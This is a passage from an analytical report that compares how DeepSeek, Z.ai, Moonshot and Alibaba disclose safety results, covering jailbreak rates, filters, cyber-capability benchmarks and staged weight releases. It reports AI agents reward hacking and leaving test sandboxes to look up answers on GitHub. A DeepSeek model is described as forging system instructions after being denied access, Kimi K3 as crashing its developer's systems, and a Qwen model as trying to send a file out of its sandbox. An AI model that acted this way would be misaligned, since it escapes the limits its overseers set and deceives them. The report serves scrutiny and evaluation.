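| HarmBench only (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 83.0 |
| Unsafe answers, direct questions | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.6 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | 85.9 | 4.3 | 36.4 | 26.2 | 12.1 | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| Rejections, direct questions | 5.6 | 27.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 5.4 |
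| Rejections, jailbreaks | 1.9 | 87.3 | 8.9 | 21.9 | 79.8 | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| Score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2 | 85.9 | 75.3 | 88.3 | – | 75.2 | – |

The figure 85.9% appears three times for R1, with a different meaning each time. It is a middling average on public benchmarks, a very poor result on jailbreaks and a good result across languages. The figure is useful only if the reader also records what it measures.

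### Reading the scores

The jailbreak results matter most. Without the filter, a jailbreak raised R1's share of unsafe answers from about a quarter to 85.9%, seven times o1's rate. Qwen2.5 is the most informative comparison because it also has open weights, yet it resisted jailbreaking far better.

With the filter on, 4.3% of R1's answers to jailbreaks were unsafe, a lower rate than when testers asked similar questions directly. The rate was low because the system rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak templates are often long and full of suspicious phrases, so they probably match the keyword list more often than plain questions do.

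The 4.3% is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker. V3 reviews an exchange only if the user's question contains a listed keyword, so an attacker who finds a wording without one can avoid the review. A fixed set of templates can't measure how hard it is to find such a wording. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the Nature paper, calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all of it is static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new methods.

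The benchmark averages are much less informative. Most of the models scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark except HarmBench, where R1 scored 35.0% without the filter. DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench. The other five scores are the same in both averages, so the drop in R1's average from 95.0% with the filter to 85.9% without it comes entirely from HarmBench.

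DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench score to copyright, and gives the example of R1 supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. If copyright explains most of the score, 35.0% is less alarming than it looks, but DeepSeek doesn't break the score down by type of request. Its own test suggests that copyright isn't the only problem. On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions about crime and 32.5% of those about harm to people, a category that ranges from self-harm to intellectual property violations.

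R1's written reasoning is another weak point. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and kept only the final answer, R1's unfiltered HarmBench safety score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. R1 seems to sometimes refuse in its answer after setting out much of the harmful material in its reasoning. Anyone who builds a product on the weights could reduce the risk by hiding the reasoning from users.

The language scores also need careful reading. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer, so a model that rejected every question would score 80%, more than R1 alone (74.2%) or GPT-4o (75.2%). The scores for individual languages are still useful, because an average can hide a language in which the safeguards hardly work. R1 alone ranged from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu, so DeepSeek's claim that it has no glaring weakness in any one language seems fair.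 V3 alone did have such a weakness, scoring 50.4% in Somali.

Small gaps in the table mean little. The filtered R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the direct questions and o1 to 9.0%, a difference of about six answers in 1,120. GPT-4o's ratings sometimes differ from those of human judges, which could easily account for that gap.

### Check the summary against the tables

DeepSeek's summary makes R1 look safer than its tables do. Guo and colleagues describe R1's inherent safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is about right for direct questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%. Under jailbreaks, R1's rate was almost three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek also compared R1 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, even though it had access to the November 2024 version, which it used as its judge.

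DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behavior. With the filter on, R1 gave unsafe answers to only 6.6% of them, a lower rate than any other company's model. Without the filter, R1 had the highest rate of any model in the table. Someone who planned to run the weights and read only the commentary would wrongly expect R1 alone to do well on these questions.

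Without filtering, R1 scored only about 75% on DeepSeek's direct questions, compared with the 90% pass mark in China's national standard. This suggests that the model's own safety was weak, but it doesn't show that R1 would have failed the standard, which uses different questions and took effect only after R1's launch.

### Could someone else repeat the tests?

An outside laboratory can rerun most of the safety tests because the six benchmarks and R1's weights are public. HELM had already run four of the benchmarks independently, which makes those scores the most trustworthy in the report. To reproduce the HarmBench score, a laboratory would have to use the same version of GPT-4o as judge.

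DeepSeek's own tests are harder to repeat. The supplement describes the 1,120 questions and the 2,232 jailbreak templates without printing them. An outsider could build a similar test from the list of 28 risk types, but if the results differed, nobody would know whether the questions or the model caused the difference. Readers therefore have to rely most on DeepSeek's word for the report's most striking numbers. There's little reason to doubt them, since DeepSeek would be unlikely to invent a figure as unflattering as 85.9%.

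Peer review offers some reassurance, because reviewers can ask for missing details and challenge weak methods, as they evidently did here. But it doesn't test the model again, so a reader who wants independent evidence about R1 needs an outside test.

### What the report leaves out

DeepSeek measured harmful content and jailbreak resistance but did not publish a dangerous-capability test for R1. The question set covers cyber crime and drugs, but the judge only decided whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it would have worked.

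Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. They also warn that further training could break the model's safeguards. These are important admissions, but DeepSeek could have tested both risks by retraining a copy of R1 to comply with harmful requests, then reporting how much training that took and what the model could do afterwards.

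The tests also cover only attacks on R1, and a refusal rate can't measure the risk that a model will help people break other models' safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta.

### V3.2: no results in the launch documents

DeepSeek launched V3.2 in December 2025, less than three months after the Nature paper. The same week, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published Shakeel Hashim's article *The problem with DeepSeek*. Hashim found no mention of pre-deployment safety tests in the new models' system card.

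He concluded that DeepSeek "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing", then added that the company might have run tests without publishing the results. The evidence supports the second statement, since the national standard had taken effect a month earlier and a company that follows it should have content-safety results for V3.2 on file.

But Hashim was mainly worried about whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The Chinese standard doesn't require that kind of test, and DeepSeek hadn't published one for R1 either. His suspicion is more plausible about this risk, though still unproven.

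He thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers have to test every open model before launch to catch the first dangerous one. He cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies still circulate although the original has been taken down.

Hashim also argued that the lack of transparency strengthens the case for American controls on chip exports to China and gives American companies an excuse to cut corners on safety. A missing section in a document is weak support for these political conclusions. If DeepSeek did test V3.2 in private, both arguments would be much weaker, though his complaint about transparency would still stand.

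Hashim was also writing within days of the launch, and R1's results did not appear until almost eight months after its release. Anyone who finds no results in launch week needs to check again at least once later.

### V4: several releases under one name

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 and made it generally available in August. If people could already use the preview, any safety result first published in August came four months late for them. It may also not describe the model they used, since developers usually keep training between a preview and the final release.

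As with R1, the exact name matters, because V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash and the October revision V4.1-Flash-1017 are separate releases, and a result for one doesn't cover the others. A developer that releases models quickly could publish a thorough report on V4-Pro and still leave users of its newest model without any safety figures for it.

Only V4's own papers can show whether V4 has a safety disclosure, because R1's disclosure and the gap that Hashim found in V3.2's documents both predate V4.

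A reader also needs to search those papers outside any safety section. Developers now train models on long tasks with automatic scoring, and a model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it matters for safety because a model that cheats in training may also ignore its users' intentions later.

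In R1's paper, for example, Guo and colleagues warn that a model may find shortcuts when its reward comes from another model rather than a fixed rule, and they limited that kind of training to a few hundred steps. This warning is a general statement about the method. If DeepSeek described how V4 itself cheated on a task, or how often, that would be a substantive finding about a named model and would count as a safety disclosure, even in a chapter on training.

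### The verdicts

| Release | Launch | Published safety result | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | In R1's Nature supplement | Almost nine months | Disclosed late, in another model's paper |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | In R1's Nature supplement | Just under eight months | Disclosed late and in detail, without dangerous-capability tests |
| R1-Zero and the distilled models | 20 January 2025 | None in the supplement | – | R1's results don't apply |
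| V3.2 | December 2025 | None in the system card, according to Transformer | – | No result found in launch week; whether DeepSeek tested is unknown |
| V4 | Preview April 2026, general release August 2026 | Depends on V4's own papers | – | Open |

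## Whether disclosure continues from one release to the next: Z.ai and Moonshot

DeepSeek described R1's weaknesses in detail, but less than three months later it launched V3.2 with no safety results in the system card. Finding out what a company usually publishes means following it through several releases, because a single disclosure shows only what it is able to publish.

### How to compare releases

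A table is enough for the comparison. Choosing the releases before looking at what the company published with them reduces the temptation to drop a minor version that came with nothing or add one that came with a good report. An update such as "5.2" belongs in the table if the company sells it as its main model, because an update can greatly change a model's abilities.

Each release needs two dates: the day people could first use the model and the day they could first download it. Sources often confuse the two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dates Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to 16 June 2026, while Interconnects gives 22 June. Z.ai's release schedule may explain some of the confusion. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the launch came first and the open-source release was due later that week. A gap between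 the launch and the release of the weights can therefore be ordinary, and it counts as a staged release only if the company says it is using the time for safety work.

The safety column then gets one of three entries: a result with its date, "no result found" if a search of the documents turned up nothing, or "unsettled" if a document that could contain a result still needs to be searched. It's worth keeping the last two separate, because someone who copies the table could otherwise mistake a search that wasn't finished for lack of time for evidence of secrecy.

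If a company's disclosure practice changes, the next step is to find out why. Any reason the company gives may be true, but a scandal, a new rule or a competitor's example could also have contributed.

### Z.ai's main releases

GLM-4.5's report apparently had no dedicated safety section. According to Interconnects, Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. Aohan Zeng, Xin Lv and colleagues described it that month in *GLM-5* (2026). TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) describes GLM-5.1, the April update, as a refinement of GLM-5 through post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no cyber-security benchmark results for GLM-5.2.

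The table leaves out the updates between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

| Release | First available | Weights | Z.ai's own safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | July 2025 | No dedicated safety section noted in the report |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | February 2026 | Unsettled |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Unsettled |
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-June 2026 | Due within days of launch | No cyber scores at release; some followed in August, on GLM-5.3's model card |
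| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | Cyber scores at launch and on the model card; no refusal or jailbreak results on the card |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | Unsettled |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Promised after hardening, no date | Unsettled |

On GLM-5.3's model card, Z.ai asks researchers to cite the February paper on GLM-5 as "our technical report". That paper came out six months before GLM-5.3, so it can't contain test results for the newer model. Readers who follow the citation could mistake any passage on safety there for information about GLM-5.3.

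Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training. By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at turning software flaws into attacks, so two models with the same base can differ in risk.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said it would release them in about two weeks, after completing safety assessments and strengthening the safeguards, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. It said it was waiting because the model had improved at cyber-security tasks faster than expected. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told the reporters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights.

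Z.ai planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings first, then widen access and open the API, and release the weights last. It also planned a "trusted access" program that would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to users whose identity it had verified.

Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to all subscribers of its coding plan at launch, according to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3，自称编程的开源模型*, a Chinese technology news report from ChinaZ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that subscriptions started at $18 a month. Most likely, subscribers used the model behind Z.ai's filters while the partners could test its full cyber abilities. The delay therefore kept the public from running GLM-5.3 without the filters, but not from using it.

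The request classifier and monitor on Z.ai's platform and the model's refusal training were supposed to allow legitimate work, such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorized security testing. Such work is hard to tell apart from attacks because a defender and an attacker may make exactly the same request. To judge how well the safeguards distinguish the two, readers would need to know the share of attacks they stop and the share of legitimate requests they block by mistake. Without these figures, Z.ai's account of its safeguards is a general safety claim.

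The two-week review also deserves a little skepticism. Z.ai announced its length before finishing the tests, and then released the weights on schedule, on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) says that the announced date had passed by then, but 28 August is exactly two weeks after the launch. A review meant to decide whether a model is safe to release can't have a reliable end date, because the results may show that more work is needed. Still, two weeks is a substantial delay for a company that otherwise takes days to release a model. For GLM-5.4, Z.ai has promised the weights without giving a date, so their release seems to depend on the outcome of the review rather than on a schedule.

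The announcement also worked as advertising, because delaying a model for being too good at hacking tells customers that the model is very good. Baptista and Chen point out that Z.ai's wording echoed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving security teams limited access to its Mythos model, and that Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to that approach. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. It could point to Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports.

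The stated reason could still be true. The cyber scores did rise sharply, and a company can be both worried about a model and proud of it.

### The cyber scores

Z.ai published results from three tests in the model card. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must find a security flaw in real code and prove that it exists, usually by crashing the program. In ExploitBench, the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym also tests whether a model can build attacks, with 869 tasks and a time limit that Z.ai adjusted for how fast each model generates text.

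| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

News reports focused on the first row, where GLM-5.3 scored highest. Its lead over Fable 5 is about ten tasks out of 1,507, and Z.ai ran the test on its own model only once, so the order of the leading models means very little.

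In the other rows, which matter more, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score and solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks. It was still well behind the American models at building attacks. But those models' developers can filter requests and ban users, while Z.ai gave up that control over GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch.

Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cyber-security safeguards, scored 83.8% on CyberGym. But Z.ai's model card lists the same score under Fable 5 "w/ fallback", which suggests the safeguarded product. If that label is right, the results don't show how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos 5.

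"Faster than we expected" also needs some context. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, whereas the card's heading, "Emergent Cyber Capability", implies that the skill arose on its own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and got one that had also become much better at exploiting them. That seems plausible, but the two skills are closely related, so a developer who trains for the first should test for the second from the start.

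### What Z.ai published with the weights

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. By then Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety evaluations, so this was the obvious time to publish the results.

The model card includes the cyber scores, the remark about unexpectedly fast progress and long notes on how Z.ai ran its benchmarks. It doesn't include a refusal rate, a jailbreak test or any account of what the security partners found. Many programmers were using the model anyway, and Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in a month.

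The cyber scores on the card are the same as those Z.ai announced on launch day. According to ChinaZ, Z.ai hardened the model to limit its potential for attacks while preserving its value to defenders. If the hardening had reduced the model's cyber ability, the ExploitBench score of the released weights should be lower than 54.4. Z.ai may have copied the launch table without retesting the model after hardening it, or the hardening may have only taught the model to refuse more requests. The card doesn't show which explanation is correct, though they have very different consequences for someone who removes the refusals.

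Other developers soon tested the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged them weak in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, though these researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

Z.ai did add a safeguard in the license for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 had the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with a model, but the new license has more conditions. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that some companies that host the model for others have to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a certain amount. This could improve safety for the many people who use the model through a hosting company. It doesn't affect a criminal group that runs its own copy, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modify or use the public weights. The trusted-access program has the same limit,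 since it governs who can use certain functions on Z.ai's own platform. That is why *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, in contrast to the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the benchmark notes, Z.ai explains that it removed certain files and blocked most websites during the cyber tests "to prevent the agent from cheating". It evidently had reason to expect cheating, but it does not report how often GLM-5.3 tried. That figure would have been a substantive finding about the model's behavior and one of the more useful items on the card.

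Z.ai has written about such behavior elsewhere. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026. He found that Z.ai, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi had all reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test environment, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Is a high cyber score a safety disclosure?

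Whether a benchmark score counts as a safety disclosure depends partly on what the developer does with it. Z.ai reported specific scores for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test for dangerous capabilities, and held back the model's weights because of the ability those tests measure. The scores therefore count as a safety disclosure for GLM-5.3.

But Z.ai put the scores in a list of the model's strengths, directly below its coding ability, and described the CyberGym result as "state of the art". Developers who use cyber skill as a selling point have a motive to publish high scores and leave out low ones, so a missing score is hard to interpret. Z.ai reported no cyber results when it released GLM-5.2, then published the model's scores two months later in a table where they made its successor look good. A reader in June could have taken the lack of scores to mean that GLM-5.2 had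 little cyber ability, although it later scored 77.2% on CyberGym.

Z.ai has not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit, so nobody outside the company knows whether its model's score of 54.4 on ExploitBench was close to a limit, or whether Z.ai would have released the weights if the model had scored 78.

It is probably best to record ability and safeguards separately. GLM-5.3 then has a result for ability but none on its card for how well it refuses. GLM-5.2 has a result for ability, but it was published late and in another model's document. Z.ai's table also includes Kimi K3, but those figures come from a competitor's test, so they don't count as disclosure by Moonshot.

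### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller sister model to GLM-5.3, on 26 August and released its weights the same day under the permissive MIT license. It released the weights of GLM-5.3 two days later. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had already offered the model anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Companies do this to get honest reactions before a launch. For a safety check, this means that use began before 26 August, and early users couldn't have looked up the developer's documents because they didn't know who the developer was.

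Z.ai delayed one model for safety but released the smaller Flash at once. This is inconsistent only if Flash is also good at building cyberattacks. A smaller model may be much weaker at this, in which case there was less reason to wait. A score on ExploitBench or a similar test, published on Flash's own card, would help settle the question. If Z.ai tested Flash and found little cyber ability, publishing the score would have been an easy way to justify the different treatment.

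### The public list of vulnerabilities

On the day it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a website listing security flaws its models had found in other people's software. Z.ai's disclosure ledger included 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, with 107 rated critical and 990 high-risk. The oldest dated from 1981. Z.ai had made only 53 of them public, including flaws in the Linux kernel and Apple's Safari browser. It had not yet disclosed the other 2,383, which is normal while the software's makers fix them.

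This was potentially better evidence than a benchmark because it concerned real software, but it was hard to check. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai had worked with more than ten security teams, including groups at Tsinghua University and Tencent, in a campaign that began with GLM-5.2. The totals don't separate GLM-5.3's work from that of the human experts.

The total of 2,436 also came after an initial screening, and such screenings can leave in many false alarms. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, by the Italian technology company noze, cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which researchers recorded 759 program crashes and manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities among them. Z.ai's screening may have been far stricter, but outsiders could examine only the 53 public cases.

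Some time after 18 August, Z.ai removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through the state's vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that Chinese companies can disclose such information only as far as the government lets them. Chinese rules do control how companies and researchers report software flaws, so he may well be right. He doesn't cite an order to take the list down, though, and Z.ai was already sending its findings to two of the state databases at launch. The company could also have had second thoughts about publicizing more than 2,000 unrepaired flaws.

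Whatever the reason, a reader who wants to know what GLM models can do to real software has lost a source. This is a good reason to save a dated copy of every document used in a comparison, because in an overview made in December, a withdrawn disclosure looks the same as one that never existed.

Z.ai was more forthcoming in September about its programming assistant, ZCode, which had been uploading users' code to cloud servers without their consent. Reuters' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* calls the company's statement a rare public disclosure of a security breach by a Chinese AI developer. Z.ai apologized, published the assistant's source code and promised to release an independent assessment in full. But it disclosed the problem only after developers had complained online. The table of model results does not include the incident because it concerned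 a product's handling of data.

### Moonshot's main releases

Moonshot started from a better position, with the section on safety evaluations in its Kimi K2 report.

| Release | First available | Moonshot's own safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Safety evaluations in the technical report, two and a half weeks after launch |
| Kimi K2.5 | First half of 2026 | Unsettled |
| Kimi K2.6 | First half of 2026 | Unsettled |
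| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | An account of system crashes during training; other results unsettled |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, weights on 4 November | Cyber score with and without training restrictions |

Outside researchers have evaluated K2.5, and the British and American AI institutes jointly tested K3 in July, but a company's record should include only what the company published. K2's results don't substitute for results on the later models, because Moonshot trained those models to act as agents, and an agent can do harm in ways that a test of written answers doesn't measure.

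Moonshot said that K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, and explained that more capable agents "explore more aggressively". This is a real finding, since it describes harm that a named model caused. It would be more useful if Moonshot had also said how often the crashes happened, because anyone planning to give K3 access to an office network would need the rate to judge the risk.

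Colville found that Moonshot wrote about its trouble controlling the agent but didn't mention K3's tendency to leave its test environment to look for answers, which an American start-up observed in August. Moonshot may not have seen this behavior in its own tests, or may have seen it and left it out. Of the developers whose papers he read, Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached GitHub by another route after being denied access, and had tried to forge official system instructions.

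### The September review and the October limits

In September 2026, researchers got Kimi models to give dangerous answers about killing people and making biological weapons. Moonshot began a review, according to a single sentence in Mint.

A review is a sensible response, but to make it a safety disclosure, Moonshot would have to say which models gave the answers, how often the researchers' method worked, and how often it still works after any changes. The list of models is especially important to people who downloaded an earlier Kimi, because they need to know whether theirs is affected.

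The next major release, K3.1 Pro, came a month later, with the restrictions on cyber-security training that lowered its score on a set of hacking problems from 90.5% to 81%. The share of problems it failed to solve doubled, but the restrictions are still a modest safeguard.

Moonshot's disclosure is nevertheless better than Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, because it gives a figure for each version, so a reader can see what the restrictions achieved. Z.ai published the same set of scores before and after the hardening. A second ExploitBench score, for the released weights, would have shown whether the two weeks of hardening had made the model any less dangerous.

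Readers can't use Moonshot's figures to track its progress from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The K3 scores in Z.ai's table come from other tests, and a different developer ran at least some of them. If Moonshot uses the same problem set for its next model, readers will be able to compare successive Moonshot models for the first time. Companies often change benchmarks between releases, sometimes for good reasons, such as when models have solved nearly every problem in the old one. A careful developer would then report results on both benchmarks for one release, so that readers can relate the new scores to the old ones.

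The September review may not explain the October limits, even though they followed it closely. The limits concern hacking, while the dangerous answers that prompted the review were about violence and biological weapons. Z.ai's example in August may have had more influence, along with the government's new safety framework and the year's incidents with American agents. Testing how often the current Kimi models and the older downloadable versions still give such dangerous answers would show whether the problem that prompted the review persists.

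## What Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun publish

Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its restrictions on cyber-security training. Within a month, Tencent and Alibaba announced similar restrictions on their flagship models, but neither is known to have published such a comparison. Alibaba did report some findings about Qwen4-Max, and MiniMax described a serious incident with M4. It is unclear whether ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun have published safety results for their latest models.

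### What Alibaba reported about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and launched the model five days later. Its launch statements on safety describe the model's training and test results.

Stan reports that Alibaba removed the training data meant to improve cyberattack skills but kept the data on defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. Singh adds that when Alibaba trained the model to write software, it checked whether the code was secure as well as whether it worked (*Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, 2026). The checks covered flaws such as code injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a program, and broken access controls, which let users reach data they shouldn't see.

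Three other statements about Qwen4-Max come closer to reporting results. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) says that Alibaba's own experts reviewed the model and concluded that it had become substantially better at cyber defense and significantly safer against offensive use. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese news report, says that internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* says that the model did better than its predecessor on a test of writing secure code.

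Alibaba's launch-day statements about Qwen4-Max count as a safety disclosure, because Alibaba would have had to word them differently if the tests had gone badly. The disclosure is limited, though, since none of the three news reports gives a figure and La Opinión notes that nobody has independently verified the evaluations.

The finding about dangerous tasks matters most. Researchers call the extra help a model gives someone "uplift". One way to measure it is to compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who use ordinary tools such as web search. The result depends heavily on who takes part, how long they have and whether the testers switched off the model's refusals. A small or short test can easily find no evidence of uplift from a dangerous model, so readers need to know how Alibaba ran its evaluations before they can rely heavily on the finding. Testing with the refusals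 on would at least be defensible for Qwen4-Max, because users can't download the model and retrain it.

The result on secure code measures whether the model introduces security vulnerabilities into the software it writes, which is useful to companies that want to use it for programming. This has little to do with whether the model would help someone attack another program.

The experts' conclusion that the model is "safer against offensive use" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model is worse at building cyber attacks, or that it is just as capable and refuses more often. Alibaba also kept the data on finding flaws, and Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that a model trained to find flaws can become much better at exploiting them. Scores for Qwen4-Max and its predecessor on a test such as ExploitBench would show whether this happened with Qwen4-Max.

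The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans to release the weights of smaller models in the series. One of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is already out. The findings about Qwen4-Max don't apply to these models, so they need their own tests, including tests of versions that have been trained not to refuse.

Alibaba had a recent reason to take more care with its open models. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test. None of the three findings about Qwen4-Max clearly covers this kind of behavior. A relevant result would be the share of long tasks in which the model sends data without permission.

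### The Qwen3Guard filters

Alibaba has published a technical report on Qwen3Guard, a group of models that screen users' prompts and a chat model's responses. These filters do roughly the same job as the second stage of DeepSeek's risk control system.

Alibaba's Qwen team includes the question "How can I make a bomb?" as an example in its instructions for the Qwen3Guard filter, which labels it unsafe and puts it in the category "Violent". When Qwen3Guard screens an answer, it also records whether the chat model refused. This helps companies notice when their chatbots are refusing too many harmless questions.

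A score for Qwen3Guard measures how well the filter classifies questions and answers, not how safe the chat model behind it is. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 attack prompts, and the filter catches 90% of those answers. The other 20 reach users. If the company switches to a chat model that gives 600 harmful answers, the same filter still catches 90%, but 60 reach users.

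Filter scores are also hard to compare. Developers have different definitions of "unsafe", so two filters can label the same answer differently and both be correct under their own rules. A high score on a public test partly reflects how closely the filter's rules match those of the people who labeled the test.

Qwen3Guard is still useful because Alibaba, unlike Z.ai, lets people download its filter. A business that runs Qwen on its own servers can run Qwen3Guard there too, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

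Alibaba also used the Qwen3Guard filter's judgments to train Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small chat model with about four billion parameters. The training raised the model's safety score on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts, from 64.7% to 98.1%, according to ToolNavs' *Qwen3Guard is now fully open source*. ToolNavs is a software directory, so Alibaba's own report would be a more reliable source for these figures.

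If the figures are right, the share of unsafe answers fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. The first figure is presumably for the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which many more people use. If so, it is a jailbreak result for a standard Qwen chat model, published after that model's launch in a report about a filter, and anyone who read only the Qwen3 report would miss it. *Improve model card*, by Hugging Face employee nielsr, proposes adding the Qwen3Guard report's summary and links to the SafeRL model's page, which would make the connection easier to find.

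A model trained to satisfy Qwen3Guard may learn to exploit that filter's errors, so the improvement is more convincing if a different judge scored it.

Alibaba's results on a small model suggest that it may be able to prevent most successful jailbreaks. It could use the same method on its flagships, and publishing a WildJailbreak score for Qwen4-Max would let customers see how that model compares.

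### Alibaba's governance principles

*Model Governance*, a page on Alibaba's website, sets out six principles for AI development, including privacy protection, "Safety and Reliability" and "Trustworthiness and Controllability". It lists safety evaluation as one phase of a model's life cycle but gives no test results.

Most of the page is about what customers may do with Qwen. Alibaba prohibits uses including fraud, surveillance without consent, the promotion of terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children. It also bans using Qwen to infer people's emotions at work or in education unless the law allows it. The wording is close to that of a ban in the EU's AI Act. In healthcare, law and finance, a qualified professional has to review the model's output before anyone acts on a high-risk decision. The list of prohibited uses doesn't include chemical or biological weapons, although the general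 ban on causing harm would cover them.

Alibaba enforces these rules through automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, and can suspend the accounts of people who break them. These measures work for Qwen4-Max, which runs on Alibaba's servers. Someone who has downloaded an open Qwen model doesn't need an account, so Alibaba would have to find the person and take legal action to enforce the rules.

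Alibaba's rules mostly limit the user rather than the developer, so the page isn't a safety framework of the kind Z.ai promised in Seoul.

### Closed and open Qwen models

Alibaba has switched between open and closed flagship models during 2026. Qwen3.7 was closed. On 19 July Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8 would be open, two days after Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*. Four months later, Alibaba returned to a closed flagship with Qwen4-Max.

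| Model | Weights | Documentation | Alibaba's own safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | Open | Technical report two weeks after launch | No dedicated safety section noted; a jailbreak score, apparently for the 4B model, came later with Qwen3Guard |
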